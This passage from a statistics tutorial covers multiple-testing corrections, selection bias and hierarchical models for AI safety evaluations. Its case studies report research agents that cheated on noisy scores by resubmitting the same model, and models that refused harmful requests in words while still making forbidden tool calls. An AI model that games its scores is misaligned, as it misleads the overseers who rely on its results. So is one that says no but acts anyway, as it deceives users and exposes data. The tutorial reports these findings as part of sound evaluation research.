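| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
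| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Significant results** | **2** | **2** | **6** | **1** |

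*Bonferroni* divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, at 5% or less. With ten tests, each has at most a 0.5% probability of a false positive, and the probability of at least one is never more than the sum of those probabilities, which is at most 5%. This is true however the tests are related.

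*Holm's procedure* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. Here it stops at the third, 0.008, which is above 0.05/8. To see why the looser cutoffs are safe, suppose four of the ten benchmarks have no true effect. When the procedure reaches the first of those four, it has passed at most six others, so the cutoff is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's procedure therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, under any dependence between the tests, and never finds fewer results. For example, a third p-value of 0.006 would have passed Holm's cutoff but not Bonferroni's, which is 0.005 for every test.

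The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/10. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, here 0.028, and declares that result significant along with every result with a smaller p-value. This controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The proof requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. One-sided tests meet this requirement if their errors are jointly normal and positively correlated, but two-sided tests do not always meet it.

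*Benjamini-Yekutieli* divides each Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. It controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on each other, but yields only one significant result here. Holm's procedure yields two and gives a stronger guarantee, so it can be the better choice when only a few results are strong.

Benjamini-Hochberg is useful for a first look at a large suite, but benchmarks that are easy to improve on can distort its results. Suppose the team adds ten benchmarks that resemble its training data, each with a p-value of 0.0001. The p-value of 0.04 now ranks 17th out of 20, which raises its cutoff to 0.0425 and makes it significant, although nothing about that benchmark has changed. With Bonferroni, the extra tests would lower the cutoff to 0.0025, so the result at 0.004 would no longer be significant.

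### Corrections cannot repair bad p-values

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used the Bonferroni correction for a set of planned comparisons. The paper studied whether models that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out through tool calls, for example by querying a database of patient records. It tested six models with three system prompts (standing instructions to the model): one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. Comparing each pair of prompts gives three comparisons per model, or 18 in total, so the corrected cutoff is 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. All 18 p-values were below 0.05, and 16 were below the corrected cutoff.

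The other two were 0.007 and 0.017. Holm's procedure would have accepted both, because its last two cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.05. But the p-values may be too small in the first place. Each model faced about 756 trials per system prompt, but these came from only 84 different requests, each repeated nine times. The tests pooled the trials as if they were independent. If repeats of the same request correlated at 0.5, the design effect would be 5 and the p-value of 0.007 would become about 0.23. (Matching the requests across system prompts would recover some of the lost precision.)

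Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that pooling repeated runs makes the standard errors too small. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run of each configuration and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Of the 16 significant comparisons, 13 remained significant, including those between the neutral prompt and the safety prompt for all six models.

Ignoring variation between training runs can do more damage. Suppose test items give each measured effect a standard error of 2 points, and random variation between training runs adds a standard deviation of 4.2 points to the difference between the models. A test that accounts only for the items will give a significant result on about 40% of benchmarks with no true effect, and on about 16% even with a Bonferroni correction for 53 tests. If the training variation is shared across benchmarks, these false positives will all be in the same direction.

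### On how many benchmarks is the effect real?

Sometimes the number of benchmarks that improved matters more than which ones they were. A *partial conjunction test*, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008, tests the claim that the effect is real on at least u of N benchmarks. Its simplest version has the p-value

(N − u + 1) × (the uth smallest p-value).

If the effect is real on only u − 1 benchmarks, those might take the u − 1 smallest p-values. The uth smallest is then the lowest of the N − u + 1 benchmarks with no effect, so the test applies a Bonferroni correction for that many. With the ten p-values above, the results are:

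- at least 1 of 10: 10 × 0.001 = 0.010
- at least 2 of 10: 9 × 0.004 = 0.036
- at least 3 of 10: 8 × 0.008 = 0.064

The data therefore support "at least 2 of 10" with 95% confidence. This version allows any dependence between the tests and always gives the same number as Holm's procedure. Another version, based on Fisher's method, adds the logarithms of the uth smallest p-value and all larger ones, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. It supports "at least 6 of 10" because it can combine several moderately small p-values into strong evidence, but it requires independent tests.

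*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) simulated 100 tests with no true effects, 66 of them in two correlated groups, which violates the Fisher version's requirement that the tests be independent. The Fisher version falsely indicated at least one real effect in 23% of simulations, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version. At least one p-value was below 0.05 in 94% of simulations.

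They then reanalyzed published comparisons of language-processing systems:

| Comparison | Data sets | p-values below 0.05 | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parsing, Mate and SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sentence parsing, Mate and Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Labeling parts of speech | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Word similarity | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

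Dror and colleagues recommend the Fisher version for the first three rows, where the data sets share no items, and the Bonferroni version for the other two, where they share some. Compared with the counts from those versions, the usual count was too low for Mate against Redshift (2 instead of 5) and too high for sentiment (10 instead of 6). But they judge independence only by whether the data sets share items. When the same two trained models are used in every test, as in the word-similarity row, luck in training can also make the results dependent.

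The parts-of-speech analysis has a more basic problem. It was meant to count the languages in which a new model, MIMICK, beat an older one. Holm's procedure identified six languages, but MIMICK had scored lower in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), so the p-values evidently measured the strength of a difference and not its direction. The Fisher version's "at least 16 of 23" can't be a count of improvements, since MIMICK scored higher in only 13 languages. If we apply the Bonferroni version to each direction separately, the same p-values support at least three improvements and at least three losses.

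The standard partial conjunction tests are also conservative. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (Liang, Zhang and Janson, 2024) explains that these tests' false positive rate reaches the full 5% only if the effect is real on exactly u − 1 benchmarks and enormous on each. With weaker effects, the tests miss many true claims. The paper proposes a more sensitive test, but that test assumes the benchmark results are independent, which is hard to justify when the benchmarks are run on the same two models.

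### The 30 gains and 3 losses

The OpenAI team used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and 33 of 53 results were significant. Assuming the usual 5% level, the cutoff for p-values was 33 × 0.05/53, or about 0.031. This was a mild correction, since Bonferroni's cutoff would have been about 0.0009. If the p-values are sound, we should expect fewer than two of the 33 results to be false positives.

That expectation applies to the whole list, and the three losses could be less reliable than the 30 gains. A benchmark with no true effect has about a 1.6% chance of showing a significant loss at this cutoff. Even if all 53 true effects were zero, there would be only about 0.8 false losses on average, or about a quarter of the three observed. In this worst case, the chance of three or more false losses would be about 5% if errors were independent, so at least one of the three is probably a real difference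 between the two models. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the losses, but they report no significant loss on their ten internal health and mental health evaluations.

The 30 significant gains also don't show that at least 30 evaluations truly improved. The Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction test for that claim multiplies the 30th smallest one-sided p-value by 24. That p-value would have to be about 0.002 or less to support the claim with 95% confidence, but Benjamini-Hochberg accepted one-sided p-values up to about 0.016. The true number of improvements could still be higher than 30, since 14 of the 20 undecided results were gains.

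### Harms are easier to miss

These corrections protect against false claims of benefit, but they also make real harms harder to detect. Suppose an intervention has a true effect of −3 points on one benchmark, with a standard error of 1 point. An uncorrected test would detect the loss 85% of the time, but a test with a Bonferroni correction for 53 tests would detect it only 38% of the time.

In safety work, a false alarm usually means some time spent rerunning a benchmark and reading the answers, while a missed harm may reach users. It therefore makes sense to correct for multiple tests when testing for gains, but to investigate losses without correction. A team can also name in advance a few benchmarks on which a loss would be unacceptable, and correct only for those. With three such benchmarks, the chance of detecting the 3-point loss is 73%.

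Finding no significant loss is weak evidence that nothing got worse, because even a large loss may not be statistically significant on a small benchmark. A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a set margin. Researchers choose this margin in advance as the largest loss they would accept, such as 2 points. The null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least that large, and they reject it only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies above −2.

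With that margin, three of OpenAI's four capability checks would pass, including the HMMT mathematics problems, where the interval starts at −1.1. Instruction-following would fail. Its estimated effect was a gain of 1.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.5 to +5.9, so a loss of 3 points is compatible with the data. It would pass with a margin of 5 points, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results.

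Chen and colleagues used a looser rule to check that safety training had not damaged small models. They rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. All ten of the methods they reported passed, although all ten lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 prompts, the rule could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. An ordinary test of the difference would have detected drops of about 8 or 9 points, and so probably all five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule "rules out a collapse" and does not show that capability is unchanged. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would have needed about 1,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing a harmless method, or fewer with a paired comparison.

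Cartagena and Teixeira interpret a similar null result more carefully. They tested whether blocking forbidden tool calls discouraged models from attempting them, and found no significant difference for any model. The largest difference was 4.5 percentage points, but their tests could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more. They report detecting no deterrent effect and say a smaller one remains possible.

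Researchers don't need to correct for the number of tests when they claim that no benchmark got worse by more than the margin, because the intervention has to pass every test. In the partial conjunction formula, u equals N and the multiplier is 1. But the estimate for each benchmark has to be precise. Suppose an intervention has no true effect on any of 53 independent benchmarks, and the margin is 3 points. It would pass all 53 tests less than 1% of the time if the standard error on each benchmark were 1 point, and about 94% of the time if it were 0.6 points.

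### Selecting the best of 150 methods

A paper may report only one method even though the team tried many. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by noise. The highest of 150 values from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the top-scoring method will look about 10 points better than it is. Its one-sided p-value would be about 0.005 if it were tested as the only method. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 150, giving about 0.7. If some methods really are better than others, the top-scoring method is probably one of the better ones, and less of its lead comes from noise.

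Chen and colleagues faced this problem in a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in August 2026. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent safety-training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those benchmarks.

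The agents typically tried about 150 methods per failure, ranging from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed between 26% of the headroom (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

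For each of the ten failures, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten. The researchers then took the leading methods for each failure and chose the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark. This selection made the score a biased estimate for the chosen method, so they also tested with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge scores the conversation. In these audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. They also kept their gains on the hidden benchmarks when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

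These checks make it very unlikely that the improvements came only from selecting lucky scores. But the winning scores are still inflated, which matters when comparing the agents with people. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers also contributed a total of 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but there were only about four human ideas per failure. If every idea were equally good and equally noisy, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

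A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, the team used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
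| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median method achieved almost all of the improvement, and on deception the winner was no better than the median. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop predicting audit results once a method does well on them, that the small models may be near the limit of what this much training can achieve, or that returns may be continuing too slowly to detect with four methods. Selection may also contribute, since lucky scores are more common at the top of a ranking.

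Selection can also favor methods that work on only one benchmark. When a team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two others it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, but on a third, InjecAgent, it closed 69.4%. If InjecAgent had been the only hidden benchmark, the method would have appeared to generalize almost perfectly. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimized one benchmark, and the winning methods' average change on three unseen measures was close to zero. Fresh items from the same benchmark would correct for lucky scores but wouldn't reveal this specialization. To detect it, researchers need several different benchmarks that played no part in the selection.

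The same applies when the audit score is what's being optimized. In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri to score them. The best one reached an alignment score of 65%, while the released model reached 72%. Because Petri also guided the search, some of that 65% may come from selection or from training that specialized in what Petri measures.

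### Choosing the analysis in advance

Researchers can select among analyses as well as methods. With four scales, five summaries and several tests, an analyst has dozens of ways to analyze the same scores, before deciding which benchmarks to include. If an intervention did nothing, five independent analyses would give at least one significant result 23% of the time. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the risk of a false positive is lower, but a reader can't calculate a correction without knowing how many analyses the analyst would have been willing to try.

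The remedy is to write down the main choices before seeing any results. These include the suite, the scale, the main summary and its test, the set of claims to correct together, the margins for harm and the rule for choosing a method. If the team also fixes the order of its tests, it can run each one at the full 5% level, provided it stops at the first that isn't significant. The familywise error rate stays at 5% because a false positive can occur only if the first false claim in the order passes its test.

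Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe each method and its rationale before training and didn't let them change the description later. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale to fit the score, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best of 150 methods.

Researchers who plan their tests in advance can still explore the data, as long as they label what they find as exploratory. Cartagena and Teixeira corrected their 18 planned comparisons for multiple testing and treated breakdowns by subject as exploratory. In one breakdown, legal scenarios produced 108 of the 219 cases in which a model given the safety prompt refused in words but made the forbidden call. Researchers would need to test the models on new legal scenarios to confirm that legal requests are especially prone to this.

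## How much the effect varies from task to task

As in the invented suites in the first section, interventions with the same mean effect can differ greatly in how much their effects vary from task to task. Noise would make the measured effects differ even if the true effects were identical, so the size of the real variation can't be read directly from the measured effects. A *hierarchical model*, also called a random-effects model, separates the real variation from the noise and uses the real variation to predict the effect on a new task.

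### The model

The measured effect on task i is

y_i = θ_i + e_i,

where θ_i is the true effect on that task and e_i is an error with a known standard error. The true effects come from a distribution, usually a bell curve, with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation τ (tau). Tau is the *between-task spread*. Testing more items makes the errors smaller, but it doesn't change tau.

A *common-effect model* assumes that tau is zero, so every task has the same true effect and the measured effects differ only because of noise. That assumption might be reasonable for ten repetitions of one experiment, but it rarely is for a suite that mixes deception, health advice and coding.

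The hierarchical model assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*. Before seeing the results, the analyst should have no reason to expect a larger effect on one task than on another. Predictions for new tasks also require those tasks to resemble the ones in the suite, as the first section explained.

Frequentists and Bayesians both use this model. The variance of the measured effects is, on average, τ² plus the error variance, so the simplest frequentist method estimates τ² by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured effects. A Bayesian analyst gives μ and τ prior distributions and calculates a posterior for them and for every true effect. The two approaches usually agree when there are many tasks. With few tasks, the Bayesian approach has the advantage of including uncertainty about τ in its predictions, but the prior matters more.

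### Ten tasks with a mean gain of 4 points

Suppose a suite has ten tasks. Each measured effect has a standard error of 2 points, and the ten effects have a mean of +4 points and a standard deviation of 5 points.

1. The variance of the measured effects is 25, and noise accounts for 2² = 4 of it. That leaves 21 for τ², so tau is about 4.6.
2. The standard error of the mean is 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. With ten tasks, the 95% interval is 2.26 standard errors on each side, from 0.4 to 7.6.
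3. The true effect on a new task differs from the estimated mean for two reasons: tasks vary, and the estimate of the mean is itself uncertain. The combined standard deviation is √(21 + 2.5), or about 4.8. The 95% *prediction interval*, which should contain the true effect on a new task of the same kind, therefore runs from about −7 to +15.

| | Common-effect model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
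| Spread of true effects (tau) | 0, by assumption | 4.6 points |
| 95% interval for the mean | 2.8 to 5.2 | 0.4 to 7.6 |
| 95% interval for a new task | 2.8 to 5.2 | −7 to +15 |
| Chance that a new task is harmed | almost none | about 1 in 5 |

The mean is significantly positive in both columns, yet under the hierarchical model the intervention would harm about one new task in five. The common-effect model is clearly wrong here, because if all ten tasks had the same true effect, measured effects this scattered would occur in fewer than one in ten million suites.

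Adding tasks makes the estimate of the mean more precise but barely narrows the prediction interval. With a thousand tasks and the same spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 3.7 to 4.3. The prediction interval would still run from −5 to +13, and about one new task in five would still be harmed. To narrow the prediction interval, the developer would have to change the intervention or find out which kinds of task it harms.

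Tau also affects how much each task counts when the standard errors differ. A common-effect analysis weights each task by 1/SE², so a task with a standard error of 1 point counts 16 times as much as one with a standard error of 4. A hierarchical analysis weights each task by 1/(SE² + τ²). With a tau of 4.6, the first task counts only about 1.7 times as much, because the effect on a single task, even if measured perfectly, can differ from the average effect across tasks.

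The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the OpenAI study. Jagadeesh and colleagues list scores for 13 evaluations outside the trained traits, with a mean gain of 6.1 points and a standard deviation of 6.2. If each effect had a standard error of about 3 points, tau would be about 5.4, the prediction interval would run from about −6 to +18, and the chance of harm on a new evaluation would be about 15%. That is close to the 17% of evaluations in the full suite (9 of 53) that showed no measured gain, although some of those nine may be noise. It is doubtful that a bell curve fits these 13 results, since the largest gain was 21.8 points and the only loss was 0.3.

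### Shrinkage

The hierarchical model also changes the estimate for each task in the suite. Suppose one of the ten tasks has a measured effect of −4 points. The other tasks suggest that effects are usually around +4, so part of the −4 is probably bad luck. The best estimate is a weighted average of the measured effect and the overall mean, with a weight of

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

on the measured effect. Here w is 21/25, or 0.84, and the estimate is 0.84 × (−4) + 0.16 × 4, or about −2.7. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*. It is strong when the measurement is noisy and the tasks are similar, and weak when the measurement is precise or the tasks differ a lot.

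Shrinkage helps most when the analyst looks at the extremes of a long list, since lucky and unlucky results are concentrated there. In the earlier example of 150 safety-training methods, the noise had a standard deviation of 4 points. If the methods' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 11.6 points above the mean, and shrinkage would cut that lead to about 2.3 points.

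Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, proved that shrinkage reduces the average error. If an unshrunken estimate has a mean squared error of SE², a shrunken one has

w² × SE² + (1 − w)² × τ².

The first term is the noise that remains, and the second is the error from pulling each estimate toward a mean that differs from the task's true effect. With w as above, the sum is w × SE², which is always smaller than SE². In the ten-task example, the squared error falls by 16%. If the standard error were 5 points instead of 2, it would fall by 54%. The result holds even if the true effects don't follow a bell curve, but it depends on good estimates of their mean and spread.

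Corani and colleagues needed the proof because they compare classifiers by cross-validation, which splits each data set into training and test parts many times. The training parts overlap, so the results are correlated, and earlier proofs had assumed independent results. Corani and colleagues also simulated two classifiers whose true differences in accuracy fell into two groups, around 0.5 and 2 points.

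| Data sets | Mean squared error, each estimated separately | Mean squared error with shrinkage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00036 | 0.00017 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.00014 | 61% |
| 50 | 0.00036 | 0.00012 | 67% |

More data sets improve the shrunken estimates because they make the estimates of the mean and spread more precise. In another simulation, where the true differences came from 54 artificial settings and followed no standard distribution, the error fell by about 60%.

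### When shrinkage hides a harm

The average error can fall even when the estimates for some tasks get worse. In the two-group simulation, the measurements were so noisy that the ideal weight on each was only about 0.14. With that weight, the estimates for the two groups would center on about 1.15 and 1.35 points, although the true values were 0.5 and 2. The average error would be lower, but the gap between the groups would shrink from 1.5 points to about 0.2.

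In safety work, shrinkage can hide a serious failure. For the task with a measured loss of 4 points, the ordinary 95% interval runs from −7.9 to −0.1, so the loss is barely significant. After shrinkage, the interval runs from about −6.3 to +0.9. The probability of harm is still about 93%, but a team that investigates only when the whole interval is below zero would no longer investigate this task.

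Small benchmarks are riskier. Suppose the suite includes a short test of refusing to help with weapons, with a standard error of 6 points and a measured loss of 10 points. With the same mean and tau as before, the weight on the measurement would be 0.37 and the estimate would be −1.2, so most of the loss would disappear because of nine results on other subjects. That would be correct if weapons requests were exchangeable with the other tasks, but a team that included such a test probably thought they were different.

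So shrunken estimates are good for ranking many similar tasks or guessing what a repeat of the experiment would show. If a loss on a benchmark would be unacceptable, the team should also report the unshrunken effect and its interval, and collect more items if the interval is wide.

### Why tau is hard to estimate

A suite gives one measured effect per task, and estimating a spread takes more data than estimating a mean. The table shows how uncertain the estimate of tau would be in the worked example with different numbers of tasks, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

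| Tasks | 95% interval for tau (estimate 4.6) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 to 14.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 8.9 |
| 53 | 3.7 to 5.9 |

"One in five" is a rough figure. With ten tasks, even if the mean is exactly 4, the share of new tasks harmed could be from about 8% (if tau is 2.8) to 33% (if tau is 8.9).

The estimate of tau can also be zero when the true spread isn't. If tau is 2 points and each of five tasks has a standard error of 2, the measured effects will vary no more than noise alone would predict in about a quarter of suites. The usual frequentist estimate is then exactly zero, and the analysis becomes a common-effect analysis even though no one chose one. A Bayesian analysis avoids this, but with five tasks its result depends heavily on the prior for tau.

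Luck in training causes a different error, because the standard errors in most papers cover only variation in items and answers. The method therefore counts any luck that affects benchmarks separately as real variation between tasks. Suppose such luck adds a standard deviation of 4.2 points to each difference between the models, as in an example from the previous section. In the ten-task suite, τ² would then be 25 − 4 − 17.6, or about 3.4, and τ would be 1.8 instead of 4.6. The chance that the intervention typically harms a new task would fall from about one in five to about one in fifteen. Luck that moves all the scores together doesn't change τ, and only repeated training runs can measure either kind of luck.

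### Two groups, or a few extreme effects

Mu and tau describe a bell curve completely, but other distributions can have the same two values. Here are two invented populations of tasks, each with a mean of 4 points and a spread of 4.6:

- On half the tasks the intervention gains 8.6 points, and on the other half it loses 0.6.
- On 80% of tasks it gains 6.3 points, and on the other 20% it loses 5.2.

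The first intervention is nearly harmless, while the second does real damage on a fifth of tasks. No task in either population has an effect near the mean. An analyst who knows what separates the groups should estimate a separate mean for each. Statisticians call this *meta-regression* when it uses a predictor variable. In the OpenAI study, for example, a developer who wants to predict the effect on real users should start from the mean gain of 3.6 points on production data, not from the overall mean.

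Extreme effects are harder to handle. Take the earlier suite with nine gains between 1.0 and 2.6 points and one loss of 25, and suppose each effect has a standard error of 1 point. A bell curve fitted to these ten effects has a tau of about 8.4 and a prediction interval from −21 to +19. The interval includes gains as large as 19 points, although the largest observed gain was 2.6, and it excludes the 25-point loss that occurred.

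Corani and colleagues use a Student distribution for the true effects instead. When its extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, is low, the distribution has *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme effects are more common than under a bell curve. It can therefore place most tasks close together and treat the −25 as a rare exception. However, we can't tell how rare, because one extreme loss in ten tasks is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

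Even a large suite provides little information about the tails. Corani and colleagues compared a decision tree with a classifier called hidden naive Bayes on 54 real data sets. They used a model to estimate the probability that hidden naive Bayes would most likely be better by at least a point on a new data set. The estimate was 87% with one prior for the degrees of freedom and 95% with another. They consider both priors sensible and found that the more flexible one, which gave 87%, generally fitted the data better.

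### Hierarchical models for language model evaluations

These methods are standard in medicine and the social sciences but still uncommon in AI evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released a software package to make them easier to use. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. Its models use counts of correct answers instead of average scores. In the simplest model, each domain has its own success rate, and the log odds of those rates come from a shared bell curve.

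The first example evaluates Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two domains, using 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers. The model scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because most of the answers came from that domain. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores, with a wide interval because two domains provide little evidence about performance on a third.

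For the individual domains, the hierarchical model made almost no difference. An ordinary 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, and the hierarchical model's runs from 44% to 49%, because with this many answers there is very little noise to remove. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their 95% intervals, but one standard error on each side covers only about 68%. In their second example, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests also indicated the same two differences.

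The method should matter more with small samples, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The prior for tau also has the most influence when samples are small. The prior in their first example puts 95% of its probability on a spread below 0.2 in log odds, yet the two domains turned out to differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers easily outweigh such a prior. But on a benchmark with 100 items and a score near 50%, an analyst who assumed a tau of 0.1 would keep only a fifth of the benchmark's deviation from the mean, while one who assumed a tau of 0.9 would keep 95%.

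In their third example, they ran several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents (models that use tools and work in many steps), with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks a model either always succeeded or always failed. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each observation its own success rate and can place many of those rates near 0% and 100%, fitted these results much better than an ordinary binomial model. The effect of more reasoning also varied with the task. It helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

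### Resampling instead of modeling

Bootstrap methods, which resample the data, can also account for levels. The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole groups, as described earlier for related benchmarks. A *hierarchical bootstrap* also resamples the observations within each group, such as the items within each task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this gives wider intervals.

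*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate apps. It resamples scenarios, then configurations of the environment, then individual attempts. Resampling only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty because it leaves out differences between scenarios and between configurations. The method resamples separately within each app but never resamples the apps themselves, so its intervals apply only to that set of apps.

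*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested simple confidence intervals, two resampling methods (a bootstrap of items and a cluster bootstrap) and hierarchical Bayesian models. The simple intervals and the item bootstrap ignore the hierarchical levels in the data and gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between AI models where none exist. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the levels, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

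Stability is useful when each task is expensive to run, but a strong prior or heavy shrinkage makes an estimate stable whether or not it is accurate. For a safety suite, a better test would be to leave out each benchmark in turn and count how often the prediction interval from the others contains the effect measured on the omitted benchmark, allowing for noise in that measurement.

### The same model inside a benchmark

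In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues use hierarchical models one level down, for questions within a benchmark. In these *generalized linear mixed models*, each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution. They fitted these models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions) were close to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which the analyst can partly check against the data.

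The statistical models also show how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated attempts at the same question. NIST compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One asks about small tables of data and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. Results on the tables task varied more between questions than results on the logic task, but less between repeated attempts at the same question. An evaluator who wants more precision should therefore add questions to the tables task, but might gain more from extra attempts on the logic task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) similarly separates the noise in agents' repeated attempts from the differences between tasks.

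These models estimate how much *scores* vary. The effect of an intervention can vary much less or much more than the scores do. For example, an intervention could produce the same gain on every question in a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard ones. To measure how the effect varies, the analyst has to apply the model to the differences between intervention and baseline scores.

### How much safety effects vary in practice

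Recent experiments suggest that large variation is common. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task affects its safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The fine-tuned model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, which has 500 clearly harmful requests. The same automated judge scored both, so a change of judge doesn't explain the reversal. Some of it could be noise, because at harm rates around 5% each figure has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

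They also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning so that they interfere less with a model's earlier safety training. The table shows by how many percentage points SafeLoRA reduced the rate of harmful answers compared with ordinary fine-tuning, when the researchers chose the most accurate version of each. A positive number means SafeLoRA was safer.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
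|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (mathematics problems) | +4.0 | +3.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | +2.5 | −3.1 | +5.8 | −4.0 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | +5.9 | +1.3 | +43.0 | +17.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.0 | −2.2 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The two largest gains are probably inflated. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless answers as harmful. Without those two results, the mean gain is 1.1 points and the standard deviation is 3.1. Noise explains only about 1 point of that, so tau is about 3. The prediction interval for a new combination of model and training data runs from about −5.5 to +7.7, and the chance of harm is more than one in three. The calculation is rough because the results share models and data sets and so are not fully independent.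 Someone who tested SafeLoRA only on mathematics problems would have seen gains in all four results.

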